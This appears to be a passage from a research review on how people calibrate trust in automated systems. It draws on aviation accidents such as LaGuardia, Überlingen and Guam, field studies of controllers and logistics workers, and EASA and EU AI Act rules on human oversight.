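A separate system of red lights, set into the pavement to warn drivers and pilots to keep off a runway in use, did work, but the truck drove through them (Newsday, 2026). The lights are meant to warn a driver even when a controller has approved the crossing, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained two days after the accident. The controller then tried to stop the truck by radio. One of the two firefighters on board recalled hearing "Truck 1, stop, stop, stop" and realising that the call was for them, but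 by then the truck was on the runway, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April. *Runway warning lights were functioning before deadly LaGuardia Airport collision* (McMichael, Sweeney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the truck's driver and the pilot both apparently tried to swerve.

The red runway lights went out about three seconds before the impact. Insurance Journal's *NTSB Cites LaGuardia's Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (2026) notes that the lights are designed to go out two or three seconds before an airplane reaches the intersection. This design makes sense if everyone treats red as "stop" and waits for a controller's clearance before moving, but it would be dangerous if a driver took the lights going out to mean that the runway was clear.

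The truck crew followed the controller's clearance despite a contrary signal from the automated lights. This doesn't show that they distrusted the lights, because they may not have noticed them or may have assumed that the controller knew better. Brighter lights could address the first problem, and a drilled rule that red overrides a clearance could address the second.

The controller may have relied on silence from ASDE-X, but nothing published yet establishes this. If he did, that silence was much weaker evidence than usual that there was no conflict. In the earlier invented example, silence cut the chance of a conflict from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. If ASDE-X caught only 10 percent of conflicts involving untracked trucks, silence would cut it only to about 1 in 1,100. A controller whose trust in the system was accurate overall could still trust it far too much for fire trucks. This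 is a problem of specificity, and the controller can solve it only by knowing which vehicles the system can't track.

All of this rests on a preliminary report from April 2026, which gives no probable cause. Wilder reported that the final report should take 12 to 24 months. The reported touchdown time has already changed. The March account put the truck's last warning nine seconds before impact and the jet's touchdown eight seconds before impact, while the preliminary report puts touchdown only about two seconds before the jet hit the truck.

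### Überlingen, 2002: conflicting instructions

The best-known case of a person and a machine giving opposite instructions is the collision near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Germany's aircraft accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

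A single controller in Zurich was working two positions while his colleague rested. Maintenance had taken the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and tried to call Zurich, but couldn't get through. About 43 seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and they kept descending. Both aircraft were descending when they collided just below 35,000 feet.

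The controller didn't know which TCAS advisories the crews had received. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have avoided each other. The controller's instruction came late, but it might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

The immediate causes named by the BFU were that air traffic control noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew followed the controller against TCAS. The BFU also blamed the way aviation had introduced TCAS, because international rules, airline manuals and the manufacturer's guidance were incomplete and partly contradictory on what pilots should do. It further found that the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. The crew were wrong to follow the controller, but part of their own documentation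 supported them. Their manual described the controller's instructions as the more important protection and TCAS as an additional aid.

There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a controller mixed them up. One crew followed his instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. About 100 people were hurt in the evasive manoeuvres.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to explicitly require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot has reported an advisory. Engineers also improved the logic TCAS uses to reverse its instructions when one aircraft isn't complying.

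The rule replaces calibrated judgement with a fixed priority, which makes sense here because a crew has seconds to decide and can't check whether TCAS or the controller is right. More importantly, the right choice depends on what the other crew does. If each crew independently followed TCAS nine times in ten, both would follow it in only 81 percent of encounters, and in some of the rest one aircraft would manoeuvre towards the other. A crew could correctly judge the controller to be more reliable than TCAS on average and still cause a collision by following the controller while the other crew followed TCAS.

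This argument applies only partly to yards. Two driverless tractors that meet at a junction also need to follow the same right-of-way rule, and a supervisor who overrides one without knowing what the other will do could cause the collision they are trying to prevent. But a yard can usually require everybody to stop when instructions conflict.

### Guam, 1997: a warning switched off

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The equipment that guides pilots down at the correct angle was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, and they went below the minimum height for one of the steps.

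Air traffic control at Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low for the terrain. Because the system produced too many nuisance warnings, the FAA had set it to ignore nearly everything within 54 nautical miles, almost its entire 55-mile range. The NTSB's simulation showed that without this setting, the controller would have received a warning about a minute before the crash, enough time to alert the crew.

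The Board found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. The contributing factors it listed were the captain's fatigue, the airline's training, the FAA's decision to inhibit the warning, and the FAA's poor management of the system.

This is disuse caused by false alarms, but it was an organisation, not an operator, that stopped using the warnings. A controller who ignores one alarm can still respond to the next if it looks different, but Guam's controllers never had that choice. The FAA was right to want fewer nuisance warnings, but it could have adjusted the system to the local terrain and approach paths instead of blanking out the whole area around the airport, where aircraft are most likely to be low.

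### Automated yards

There is much less evidence of this kind for yards. Aviation has an international system of independent investigations with published reports, while a collision between a driverless carrier and a stack of containers may never be reported outside the company, its insurer and the equipment supplier.

The best-known failed yard automation project was at Ports of Auckland in New Zealand. In 2016 the port began converting its container terminal to driverless straddle carriers. After delays, rising costs and incidents with the vehicles, it abandoned the project in June 2022, wrote off tens of millions of dollars and went back to manual driving.

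The decision doesn't establish that people had overtrusted the carriers or that they had learned to trust them less. A company can give up on automation because it is late and expensive, even if operators judge each machine perfectly. To classify one of the incidents, investigators would need to publish what the carrier's sensors detected, whether anyone received a warning, what that person could see, and whether they had time to stop the machine. If a carrier hits a container because its software has the wrong position for the container, the collision is a failure of trustworthiness. It is also a failure of reliance only if someone had a reason to intervene and didn't.

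Judging the carriers' safety fairly would also require a comparison with manual work. Two dock workers died at the same port in 2018 and 2020 in accidents with conventional equipment. One was driving a straddle carrier that tipped over, and the other was working on a ship when a container crushed him. New Zealand authorities prosecuted the port over both deaths. These accidents show that returning to human drivers does not remove the danger, but they provide no evidence about how people rely on automated machines.

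LaGuardia is probably the aviation case that applies best to yards. Some systems for keeping people away from machines depend on tags that workers wear or devices fitted to vehicles. Such a system would fail to detect a visiting lorry driver without a tag, just as a fire truck without a transponder can go undetected, and a supervisor looking at a screen with no alerts would have no sign that anyone was missing from it. The comparison doesn't depend on any similarity between controllers and yard staff, because the cause in both settings is a system that detects only what carries the right equipment.

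### Comparing the failures

| Accident and system | Machine's output | What people did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan National, conflict alert | Sound, but late | Controller responded with a question | Inadequate response; ignoring the alert not shown |
| Reagan National, altimeter | Probably about 100 feet too low | Helicopter crew flew by it | Reliance on an unsound output |
| LaGuardia, stop lights | Sound | Truck crew drove past | Non-compliance, reason unknown |
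| LaGuardia, surface warning | Missing | Unknown whether the controller counted on it | Possible reliance on silence |
| Überlingen, TCAS | Sound | One crew followed it, the other followed the controller | Underreliance by one crew |
| Guam, altitude warning | Suppressed | FAA had switched it off for nearly the whole area | Disuse by an organisation |

Überlingen is the only one of these accidents where the records clearly show people weighing a machine's advice and choosing against it. At LaGuardia and in the Reagan National tower, it isn't known whether anyone made a judgement about the machine at all. Nobody in these accidents accepted a bad plan from a decision tool, which is the danger most experiments on resolution advice examine. This may just be because few such tools were in operation.

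In three of the four collisions and crashes, no warning sounded because of a decision made long before. TCAS designers had set a 900-foot limit, the FAA had blanked out the area around Guam, and LaGuardia's fire trucks had no transponders. The people on duty couldn't infer these gaps from daily experience, because a system is silent both when nothing is wrong and when it can't detect the problem. To calibrate their trust better, they would have needed someone to tell them about the gaps, but closing the gaps would usually have been the better remedy.

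### Hindsight, missing successes and multiple causes

Readers of an accident report already know the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events, including a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who learned an outcome judged that it had been more likely all along, and mostly didn't notice that knowing it had influenced them. This hindsight bias makes the last alert at Reagan National look unmistakable, though it sounded the same as the others the controller had heard that evening.

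Homendy notes that strong expectations can also shape witnesses' memories, so that they recall events as more typical than they were. The controller recalled spotting the conflict in his own scan. He may have done so, or he may have heard the alert, looked up and later remembered only the looking. The recordings don't show which happened. Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by reconstructing what each person could see and hear at each moment, as the NTSB did with its visibility studies, but they still use their knowledge of where the aircraft collided to choose which moments to reconstruct.

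Accident files also leave out cases where the same behaviour did no harm. Suppose controllers respond to nine out of ten conflict alerts by first asking a pilot a question. About nine in ten accidents that follow an alert would then include such a question, even if asking made no difference to the outcome. To show that asking is dangerous, one would also need to know how often it precedes safe outcomes.

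Reagan National is unusual because investigators could count some of the close encounters that didn't end in a collision. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on the two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. Judged by collisions alone, visual separation would have succeeded in more than 99.9 percent of these encounters, and a controller who knew that rate would have had good reason to trust it. The number of close encounters was a much better sign of danger, but the FAA didn't act on the data it had.

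The causes of an accident are hard to separate. The NTSB said that a standard safety alert could have averted the collision at Reagan National, and that a TCAS advisory might have. A route further from the runway approach would probably have prevented it too. Since any one of these changes might have been enough, we can't sensibly assign a percentage of the accident to misplaced trust. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations, only two of which concern the tower's conflict alert.

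## What people at work say and do: observation, interviews and surveys

Unlike accident investigators, researchers who observe an ordinary shift can see how people use their tools when nothing goes wrong. They can also ask people why they use them that way. But they usually have no record of which of the tools' outputs were sound, so they learn a lot about people's trust in the tools and much less about whether that trust was justified.

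### Trust in the operations room

Procter and Rouncefield used ethnography, which involves closely observing people in their normal surroundings. They took notes in the two UK operations rooms, then interviewed controllers to test their own interpretation of what they had seen. The researchers distinguish trust in colleagues, in the institution that trains and qualifies them, and in tools.

Controllers adjust how they work to the colleague beside them. They leave more unsaid with someone experienced whose style they know, and take shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster and with less fuel. They are more formal with someone who qualified recently and spell out what they intend to do. Even when controllers know nothing else about a new colleague, they have a minimum of trust in that person because they trust the institution and know the colleague passed the training.

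Controllers' trust in tools is also conditional. From their own experience and from colleagues, they learn "edge cases", situations in which they should check a tool's output. Knowing how a tool works also helps them anticipate its errors. For example, a controller who knows that a conflict detector works from issued clearances can guess that it will be wrong about an aircraft whose new clearance isn't in the system yet. When controllers doubt a tool, they compare its output with that of other tools.

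Lee and See call this functional specificity, and a single trust rating can't capture it. It seems to conflict with the EUROCONTROL trials, in which most controllers said they either trust automation or don't. Perhaps those controllers also made exceptions at work that they wouldn't have described as degrees of trust.

Comparing tools helps only if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose two tools are each wrong in 1 of 50 unusual cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 1 case in 2,500. If the errors all come from wrongly entered clearances that both tools use, both will be wrong in 1 case in 50, and their agreement will falsely reassure the controller.

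Procter and Rouncefield's paper is only three pages long, and their full account is still in preparation. The paper doesn't say how many controllers they interviewed or how long they observed, and it doesn't describe any edge case in detail. It is good evidence that these ways of checking exist, but not of how often controllers use them or how many errors they catch. Observers can also see a controller consult a second display more easily than they can notice a check that the controller should have made and didn't.

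The paper describes two likely roles for an agent, recommending actions or controlling the sector under supervision, which would put different demands on this knowledge. A controller who receives recommendations still handles the traffic and can compare each proposal with their own plan. A controller who supervises the agent has less direct experience and would depend more on training and colleagues' stories.

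An agent would also have to work as part of the watch. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers keep track of how busy their colleagues are and adjust how they control traffic to suit. An agent that can't do this might keep sending aircraft to a colleague who is already struggling, even if each handover is correct by itself.

### Years with a planning system

People who use a system for years have time to learn its edge cases. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) draws on interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The interviewees included truck drivers, and the logistics company DB Schenker supported the research. This setting is closer to a freight yard than most of the laboratory tasks are, because both involve assigning vehicles and drivers to jobs.

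In her dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Patricia Kahr combined interviews with expert, long-term users of a planning tool and several experiments, including a delivery planning task that people repeated in four sessions over two weeks. The experts pointed out the system's imperfections but still came to trust it. This could be good calibration, since someone who knows where a planner goes wrong can reasonably trust it elsewhere, or it could be habit. Interviews alone can't distinguish between the two, because both kinds of user would say that the system makes mistakes and that they trust it. Kahr concluded that familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, which may not always be appropriate.

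People's memories of how their trust developed are also uncertain evidence. Someone who trusts the system today may remember being more sceptical at the start than they were. Interviews may miss people who found the system unbearable and had already changed jobs.

The experts' second complaint was that inconsistencies and frequent efforts to improve the system disrupted their trust and made the system harder to understand and control. Even an update that improves a system can make a user's knowledge of it out of date.

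In a hypothetical example, a planning system produces 500 plans a month, and 50 contain an error. Forty of the errors are in the 100 plans for refrigerated goods. A planner who has learned this checks only those 100 plans, catches all 40 errors in them and misses the other 10. Then an update cuts the total to 20 errors, spread evenly over all 500 plans. The same checks now catch 4 errors and miss 16, so more errors reach the drivers even though the system's reliability has risen from 90 to 96 percent.

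The planner has to check some of the plans they used to let through to find the new pattern, and if another update comes a month later, they have to start again. Developers could help by releasing updates less often and saying which kinds of plan each one affects. Announcing that the system is now 96 percent accurate would probably do harm, because it would encourage the planner to check less.

Frequent updates would cause the same problem in a control room, where colleagues tell each other about edge cases. They can keep warning each other about a tool's weakness long after engineers have fixed it, while none of them has yet run into a weakness the update introduced.

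### Correct by whose goal?

The logistics experts also overrode correct decisions because they wanted to protect their colleagues' well-being. An override log would count these cases as underreliance, even though the experts knew that the plan was good by its own standard.

Suppose the cheapest plan gives one driver a third late finish in a week, and the planner spends an extra 30 euros to give the run to someone else. By the software's standard this is an error, but it may be the right choice for an employer who is short of drivers and wants to keep this one. The planner need not doubt the software's ability. In Lee and See's terms, the doubt is about purpose, because the software's designers built it to save money, not to look after drivers.

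Researchers must therefore decide whose goals count before they can score appropriate reliance. The table shows invented results for one planner who reviewed 100 plans, accepted 76 and rejected 24. Reviewers judged the plans twice, first by cost alone and then by both cost and strain on drivers.

| | Cost only | Cost and strain on drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 90 | 70 |
| Sound plans rejected | 15 (17%) | 3 (4%) |
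| Unsound plans | 10 | 30 |
| Unsound plans accepted | 1 (10%) | 9 (30%) |

Judged by cost alone, the planner seems too reluctant to use the software. Under the wider standard, 12 of the 15 apparent errors were correct decisions, because those plans were too hard on drivers. But the planner also accepted 8 plans that were just as hard on drivers, and so now seems too trusting. The planner's d′ is about 2.2 by either standard, so almost all that changes is the direction in which the planner seems to err. Applying the wider standard only to the overrides would miss those 8 plans.

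A well-meant override can still be inappropriate. Somebody else has to drive the late run, the driver who was spared it might have wanted the overtime, and a planner who protects friends may be unfair to everyone else. If a yard or haulage company thinks that drivers' rest matters, it should say so before it scores anyone's reliance, and it could write limits on late finishes into the software. Planners would then have fewer reasons to override. They would still sometimes have information that the software lacks, such as that a driver has a sick child at home, and it isn't obvious that an employer should collect it.

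This problem, like Benk and Sokol's criticism of calibration, is more serious for planning than for conflict alerts, with resolution advice in between. A tool might propose an early climb that saves fuel but hands another aircraft to a colleague who is already busy. Controllers watch each other's workload closely, so some would probably reject the climb for the colleague's sake. This would be good teamwork if the colleague's sector was close to its limit, even though it would count as underreliance if fuel were the only goal.

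### Ship's officers and a collision-avoidance assistant

Officers on a ship's bridge face a problem similar to an air traffic controller's, since they must follow shared rules to keep clear of other traffic. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), Jirak and colleagues surveyed people from the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network about an assistant that recommends manoeuvres. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it. About half were captains or officers of the watch, and some were students. Of the 62 who gave their sea experience, half had more than six years, but 12 had a year or less.

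Participants saw still images of an electronic chart and of nearby ships' reported positions. They wrote down what they noticed and what they would do, then saw the images again with the assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The first scenario was a clear encounter. The second was more ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. The assistant was simulated with prepared images, and its decisions were always right.

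After each scenario, participants answered eleven of the twelve Jian items on a scale from 1 to 5. The median answer was 2 for negative statements, such as that the assistant was deceptive, and 3 for positive ones. Participants didn't think badly of the assistant but weren't ready to call it dependable, which seems sensible because they had seen only a few pictures.

Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two scenarios (p = 0.936). With 66 people who each answered twice, this result is fairly informative. It makes an average change of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation unlikely, measured against how much individual changes varied. (The paper says that the positive items were reverse-scored so that higher totals meant more trust, which would actually have the opposite effect. This wouldn't change the comparison between scenarios, as long as all the items pointed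 the same way.)

It is much less clear whether trust should have changed. The assistant was right in both scenarios, so steady trust could have been well calibrated. But an officer might reasonably expect software to do worse in a crowded, ambiguous situation, and steady trust could mean participants ignored the difference. Everyone also saw the clear scenario first, so growing familiarity could have cancelled out a loss of trust in the harder one.

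The comparisons by age and experience support few conclusions. The 66 people were split into five age groups, three with only 10 members each, so the survey could reliably detect only a large difference. In the ambiguous scenario, the difference between age groups came close to significance (p = 0.062). But Jirak and colleagues ran six such comparisons, counting those for general anxiety about technology. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about a third. They reasonably conclude that their data don't settle whether age or experience affects trust, so the survey can't show that older officers trust such an assistant as much as younger ones do.

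The officers surveyed mostly disagreed that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant. Most had already assessed the situations correctly and had nothing to change, so their answers don't necessarily indicate reluctance to take advice. The survey included few cases where the officer was wrong and none where the assistant was, so it can't show whether officers would have corrected their own errors or followed a bad recommendation.

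The written comments are more useful. Participants worried that faulty sensors or false satellite positions would lead to wrong advice, and that the assistant would badly handle a series of encounters that affect one another. They also worried that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic themselves. Others thought the assistant would give young officers confidence. Both could happen, and officers who gain confidence from a correct assistant might lose it when the assistant first fails. A simulator study could stage the failures described in these comments, such as a false position that leads the assistant to follow the rules correctly for a ship that isn't there.

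### Controllers on complacency and AI

Hendrikse (2025) analysed legislation and surveyed controllers for *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance*, a law thesis at the University of Cape Town. She had worked as an air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, but her respondents also came from the United States, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates, so the results don't describe South African controllers in particular. Controllers in these places use different equipment under different rules, so what "most" of them said may not be true of any one control room.

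Hendrikse's article for allAfrica lists complacency, overreliance and fading manual skills among the main findings. Respondents also reported that their workload rose when automation failed, which is when they most need their manual skills.

Controllers are well placed to report that their workload went up, but less so to report their own complacency. If Moray was right about monitoring, some who said they had become complacent may have been checking about as often as they should. Others may have been complacent without noticing. Controllers' reports that their skills are fading are better evidence than their reports of complacency, though a test of manual control would be better still.

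Most respondents said they didn't trust AI and didn't believe it could control traffic without a controller's input. None could say how air traffic management currently uses AI. Hendrikse presents this as a gap in their knowledge, but some respondents may have worked in units that used none. Either way, their distrust was mostly about AI in general. Calibrating trust requires a particular system with a record, and someone who distrusts "AI" in a survey might rely heavily on a conflict detector without knowing whether it uses AI. That would explain how the survey could show both overreliance on automation and distrust of AI.

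The thesis also reports that controllers follow operational procedures whether or not the procedures are accurate. Questions about trust in machines would not detect this form of reliance. If a procedure written for an older system requires controllers to accept a certain kind of output, they may accept it regardless of what they think of the new system.

But most of those surveyed also used workarounds, meaning temporary nonstandard procedures or manual steps that get past a system's limitations. They mainly blamed systems that don't work together. Hendrikse also describes controllers who still prefer to write flight details on paper because typing could slow them down when they are busy. An operations log might show both as disuse of automation, although the controllers may have trusted the system's accuracy and just found it slow. Avoiding a tool for a sensible reason can still be unsafe,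 since according to Hendrikse, workarounds led to incidents such as reduced separation between aircraft.

She decided to study automation partly because reported incidents had risen. In 2021–2022, South Africa's general aviation accidents increased by 69 percent and incidents by 77 percent over the previous year. These figures aren't good evidence against automation, because general aviation is mostly private and recreational flying and the previous year included pandemic travel restrictions.

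### Fear for jobs and doubt about machines

Workers in ports and warehouses can object to automation because they think it won't work, or because they think it will work well enough to replace people. A dockworker who believes that a driverless carrier is dangerous has low trust in it, and should be reassured if it performs better. One who expects the carrier to replace its driver may trust its ability completely, and should be alarmed by the same improvement.

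Surveys that record only whether people are for or against automation group together people with different concerns. Suppose 60 percent of the workers at each of two terminals oppose driverless carriers. At one terminal they mostly fear being hit, and at the other they mostly fear losing their jobs. A demonstration of the emergency brakes might change many minds at the first terminal, but changing minds at the second would require an agreement about jobs. Separate questions, such as "Would this vehicle stop if you walked in front of it?" and "Will there still be work for you here in five years?", would distinguish the two fears.

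PortEconomics reported in 2025 that Theo Notteboom, Thanos Pallis and Geraldine Knatz had surveyed terminal operators about the attitudes of governments, port authorities, dockworkers, local communities, shipping lines and other stakeholders towards container terminal automation. They also analyzed how those attitudes changed over time and varied by region. Fewer than 80 container terminals worldwide are automated, and all the operators surveyed had carried out automation.

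The survey therefore measures what terminal operators believe dockworkers and others think. Operators can see a strike or a slow negotiation, but they can't easily see the reasons for it. A manager who assumes that resistance is about jobs might overlook a complaint about safety. The survey also leaves out terminals where opposition stopped a project, so it probably covers places where resistance was weaker or easier to overcome. It helps explain how operators manage automation, but it can't measure dockworkers' trust in the machines.

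*From Implementation to Acceptance*, a study of mobile robots by Bosch, Caris and colleagues, draws on interviews with 20 operators, assistant foremen and coordinators at two warehouses run by a logistics company based in Belgium. The robots carry pallets from the receiving area to storage but can't lift them onto high shelves, so reach truck drivers still do that. Twelve of the interviewees worked at a chemicals warehouse and had only had an introduction to the robots. The other eight worked at a clothing warehouse where the company had already tested the robots.

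Bosch and colleagues described the first results while the analysis was still under way. Bad experiences with earlier technology or during tests could make workers sceptical or lead them to reject the robots completely. Bosch and colleagues suggest that ensuring and demonstrating safety is a good first step towards regaining trust.

It can be reasonable to judge a new robot by an old scanner that never worked if the same managers chose both, because the scanner is some evidence of how carefully the company tests equipment and whether it listens to complaints. Procter and Rouncefield describe a similar kind of institutional trust. Controllers can rely on a new colleague because they trust the system that qualified that colleague. Similarly, warehouse workers may doubt a new robot because they don't trust the people who bought it. A safety demonstration would only partly address that doubt.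 Managers would also have to fix problems that workers report during the tests.

Bosch and colleagues define acceptance as willingness to use the system every day. Acceptance differs from trust, because a worker might accept a robot they think is clumsy if it saves them a long walk. The two sites also store different goods, so any difference between their workers' answers couldn't be attributed to the robot tests alone.

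Fear of losing their jobs can affect how much people rely on a machine, even when they trust it highly. A remote crane operator who worries about being replaced may take over more often than necessary, to show that the crane still needs a person. Another may accept every plan to avoid seeming obstructive. Someone judging trust from the logs alone would wrongly infer undertrust in the first case and overtrust in the second.

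### Where answers and behaviour differ

Researchers have also followed workers over time, which makes it easier to see when trust and reliance differ. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied 51 gig drivers who used an AI tool that recommended work schedules. Their trust in the tool and their willingness to rely on it both depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were. Showing a range instead of a single figure improved trust. More detailed predictions and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low.

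A designer could therefore increase reliance without improving the tool or convincing people that it is better. A range of predicted earnings can help a driver plan if actual earnings usually fall within it. Cautious wording such as "you might earn" gives a driver little to plan with, so if it makes them more willing to follow a schedule, they may just like its tone. Willingness to rely is also self-reported, and a driver who says on Sunday that they would follow a schedule may ignore it on Tuesday.

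*Trust under Pressure* (Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) used records of behaviour on a food-delivery platform and found that adopting AI dispatch reduced drivers' accident rates by 60 percent, with larger effects for less experienced drivers. But drivers who had an accident while using the system were less likely to use it afterwards, unless they already had a lot of experience with it. Interviews could easily misjudge this reaction.

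Suppose the system cuts accidents from 5 to 2 per 10,000 deliveries. A driver who stops using it after an accident then returns to 2.5 times the risk. In an interview, that driver could explain sincerely and convincingly why the system is dangerous, but would have no memory of the accidents it had prevented. The drivers with long experience who kept using it made the better choice on average, so their tolerance of bad outcomes was appropriate. But some of them may have liked the system from the start, so experience may not be why they kept using it.

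Tolerance of errors also seems to depend on what people think produced the advice. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, report that managers reacted more strongly to errors in forecasts labelled as AI than in traditional ones, even when the two performed equally well. The logistics experts who had worked with their planning system for years were more forgiving. They could judge the system by its record, but a manager who knows only that a forecast came from AI has to rely on a general opinion of AI, much like the controllers in Hendrikse's survey.

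Interviews are still the best way to learn reasons that nobody thought to record. Few logs have a place to note that someone overrode a plan to spare a tired colleague, and a researcher with only the planning system's data would probably have called those overrides mistakes. A yard or control room could learn more by reviewing a sample of logged decisions with the people who made them, soon after the shift and without any threat of discipline. Accepted proposals will be harder to discuss than overrides, because someone who accepted a bad plan may not have noticed that there was a decision to make.

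## What regulators ask developers to show

A regulator can require that a person stays in charge of an agent, or that the developer shows people rely on it appropriately. An inspector can check that a person is in charge by looking for a reject button and reading the job description, but checking reliance takes evidence of what people do when the agent is wrong. The hypothetical yard supervisor who accepted 80 percent of sound moves and 80 percent of unsound ones would meet only the first requirement, having full authority to refuse any move but not relying on the agent appropriately.

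### EASA's levels and objectives

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, which classifies systems by who decides and who acts.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | The person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Person | Person | Uses or ignores the output |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Person or system | Person or system | Oversees the system and can override it |
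| 3A: advanced automation | System | System | Monitors remotely |
| 3B: advanced automation | System | System | None during the operation |

Conflict resolution advice is Level 1 if the controller issues every instruction. The German digital controller that carries out some tasks itself would probably be Level 2, where the user keeps "full oversight and override capability of the AI-based systems actions at any time".

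A controller with the authority to override a system may still fail to notice that an override is needed. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system, and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is a good question, but a developer could answer it with an argument instead of an experiment.

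Several objectives in Issue 2 would give users or analysts better information. Objective EXP-04 calls for "an indication of the level of confidence in the AI/ML constituent output". Under EXP-05, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions under which its performance is guaranteed. Users need both kinds of information, but a check on inputs can't flag an aircraft or truck that the system never detects.

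EASA describes explainability as "one amongst a number of contributors that build or increase the trust" of the user. It adds that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't improve trust. Such a warning helps calibrate trust if it lowers it soon enough. A developer who treats higher trust as the goal might write explanations that make unsound proposals more convincing.

Objective EXP-09 may be the most useful for measuring reliance. It calls for records that explain "the behaviour of the AI-based system and its interactions with the end user". For accident investigations, these may have to include voice communications and images of the user's workstation. An analyst could score reliance from these records, given an independent judgement of which outputs were sound. None of these objectives requires the developer to report how many unsound outputs users accept.

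### Guidance, proposals and binding rules

Applicants can use Issue 2 to prepare for approval, but it isn't law, and EASA states that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". Issue 2 applies to machine learning, so it leaves out conventional conflict alerts and TCAS, the agents with the longest operating records.

For now, EASA will accept supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, only in software below the most safety-critical levels. This restriction limits the harm from misplaced reliance but does not measure reliance.

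The legal basis for requiring human factors work is weaker for control rooms than for cockpits. Certification rules for large aeroplanes already require flight decks designed to prevent crew errors and help crews manage those that occur. The EU regulation on air traffic management covers controllers' stress and fatigue, but EASA found no requirement to consider human factors when designing controllers' equipment. A provider that changes its system must also assess the safety of the human elements, but this isn't necessarily a human factors assessment.

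New rules could close this gap. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA opened a three-month consultation in November 2025 on its first regulatory proposal for AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's plan for a second proposal that would link this general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's terms of reference for the work list the regulations on air traffic management, ground equipment and controller licensing among those it may amend. Changes to licensing could matter most for calibration if they required controllers to learn where a tool fails.

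The latest guidance, Proposed Issue 03, is also a draft, which EASA (2026) released in June 2026 for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present to overrule the system, the organisation that switches it on decides whether to rely on it.

In its September paper, EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation in safety-related work may not need formal qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". How much a developer must prove can therefore depend on how users rely on the tool. This gives the developer a motive to claim that users check everything. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, controllers detected a conflict less well with an inaccurate aid than without one, which is a good reason to ask for evidence that the checks are real and independent.

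### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

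A developer might argue that a warning in the manual and an hour of training meet the duty on automation bias. Someone who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong heading, and the article sets no limit on how often that may happen. The article also has no equivalent clause on undertrust.

Article 14 applies to air traffic control only indirectly. Under Article 108, lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write certain aviation rules. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements. Until that proposal or something like it becomes binding, Article 14 places no direct duty on developers of tools that advise controllers.

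For machinery, by contrast, the 2024 text applied the high-risk duties directly where AI was a safety component of a machine that needed assessment by an outside body. Such components could include learned software that detects people in front of a driverless tractor, but probably not a program that suggests container slots. The duties would then cover the detection software, which often works too fast for anyone to overrule, but not the slot suggestions, which a supervisor has time to judge.

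The Act has a separate high-risk category for employment, which includes software that assigns tasks based on workers' behaviour. Terminal software that rates crane operators and assigns stuck cranes to them could therefore fall under Article 14. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, so suppliers need to check how it now fits with machinery law. The high-risk duties did not yet apply in October 2026.

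### The FAA's guidance and the SMART tool

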